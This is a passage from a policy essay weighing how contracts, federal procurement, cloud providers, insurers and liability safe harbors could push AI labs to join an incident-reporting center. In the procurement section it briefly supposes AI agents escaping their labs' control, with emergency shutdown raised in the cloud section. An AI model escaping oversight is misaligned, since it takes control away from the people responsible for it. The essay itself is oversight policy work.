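**Contracts.** Labs could promise to pay an AI center for every late report. American courts enforce agreed damages that reasonably estimate the harm, but not a sum meant mainly to punish, so a clause that set damages at a billion dollars for a missed deadline would probably fail. A smaller daily amount would be more likely to hold up, especially if each lab deposited the money in advance. The contract could also let an arbitrator order a lab to admit inspectors. State legislators from California, New York and Illinois have called on labs to sign an independently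 verified agreement to pace development, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office. That agreement would need terms like these to have much effect. Even a very strict contract is still the second grade, and a joint limit on development carries the same antitrust risks as any agreement to pause.

**Procurement.** A standard contract clause already requires defense contractors that handle certain sensitive information to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. Federal agencies could add a clause requiring AI suppliers to join a center and report escaped agents. This is the quickest option for an administration that dislikes regulation, because the government would only be setting terms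 as a customer. A lab could still decline the business, and a later administration could drop the clause.

**Cloud computing.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google could require frontier labs to join a center before renting them computers. Labs need enormous numbers of computers, so the requirement could work like the security standard that card networks such as Visa and Mastercard impose on shops, which comply because they can't easily do without cards. But Google would be imposing the rule on itself, Meta and xAI have large data centers of their own, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in labs they would have to cut off. If the cloud companies agreed on the rule together, an excluded lab could also accuse them of a boycott. Each company could safely impose a smaller requirement on its own, such as making customers name an engineer who can approve an emergency shutdown at any hour.

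**Insurance.** An insurer could ask for a center's inspection reports before covering a lab, as the nuclear insurer did with INPO's. But labs, unlike reactor owners, can go without insurance, and some insurers would rather exclude AI claims than learn how to price them. Insurance would have more influence over the hospitals and banks that use the models. If their insurers charged lower premiums for using models from labs in good standing with the center, these customers would press labs to stay in good standing.

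A legislature could create a safe harbor that limits a lab's liability for certain harms, such as a customer's misuse of its model, as long as the lab belongs to an approved center and follows its rules. Ohio has done something similar for data breaches since 2018, giving companies a defense in court if they followed a recognized security framework.

This would make expulsion expensive. If membership costs a lab $30 million a year in dues, inspections and staff time, and the safe harbor saves it $200 million a year in expected lawsuits, expulsion would cost the lab a net $170 million a year. Even a lab that learns nothing from the other members would then want to stay. The center would still hold only the second grade, because a lab willing to lose that money could leave.

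Under this arrangement, if the center's rules were weak, injured people would lose lawsuits they might otherwise have won. The protection should therefore end when a lab hides an incident or ignores a warning, and it should never cover the lab's own recklessness. The delegation problem would also return, because a private center that could strip a lab of a legal protection would be exercising something close to government power. A public official should therefore review an expulsion before the lab loses its protection.
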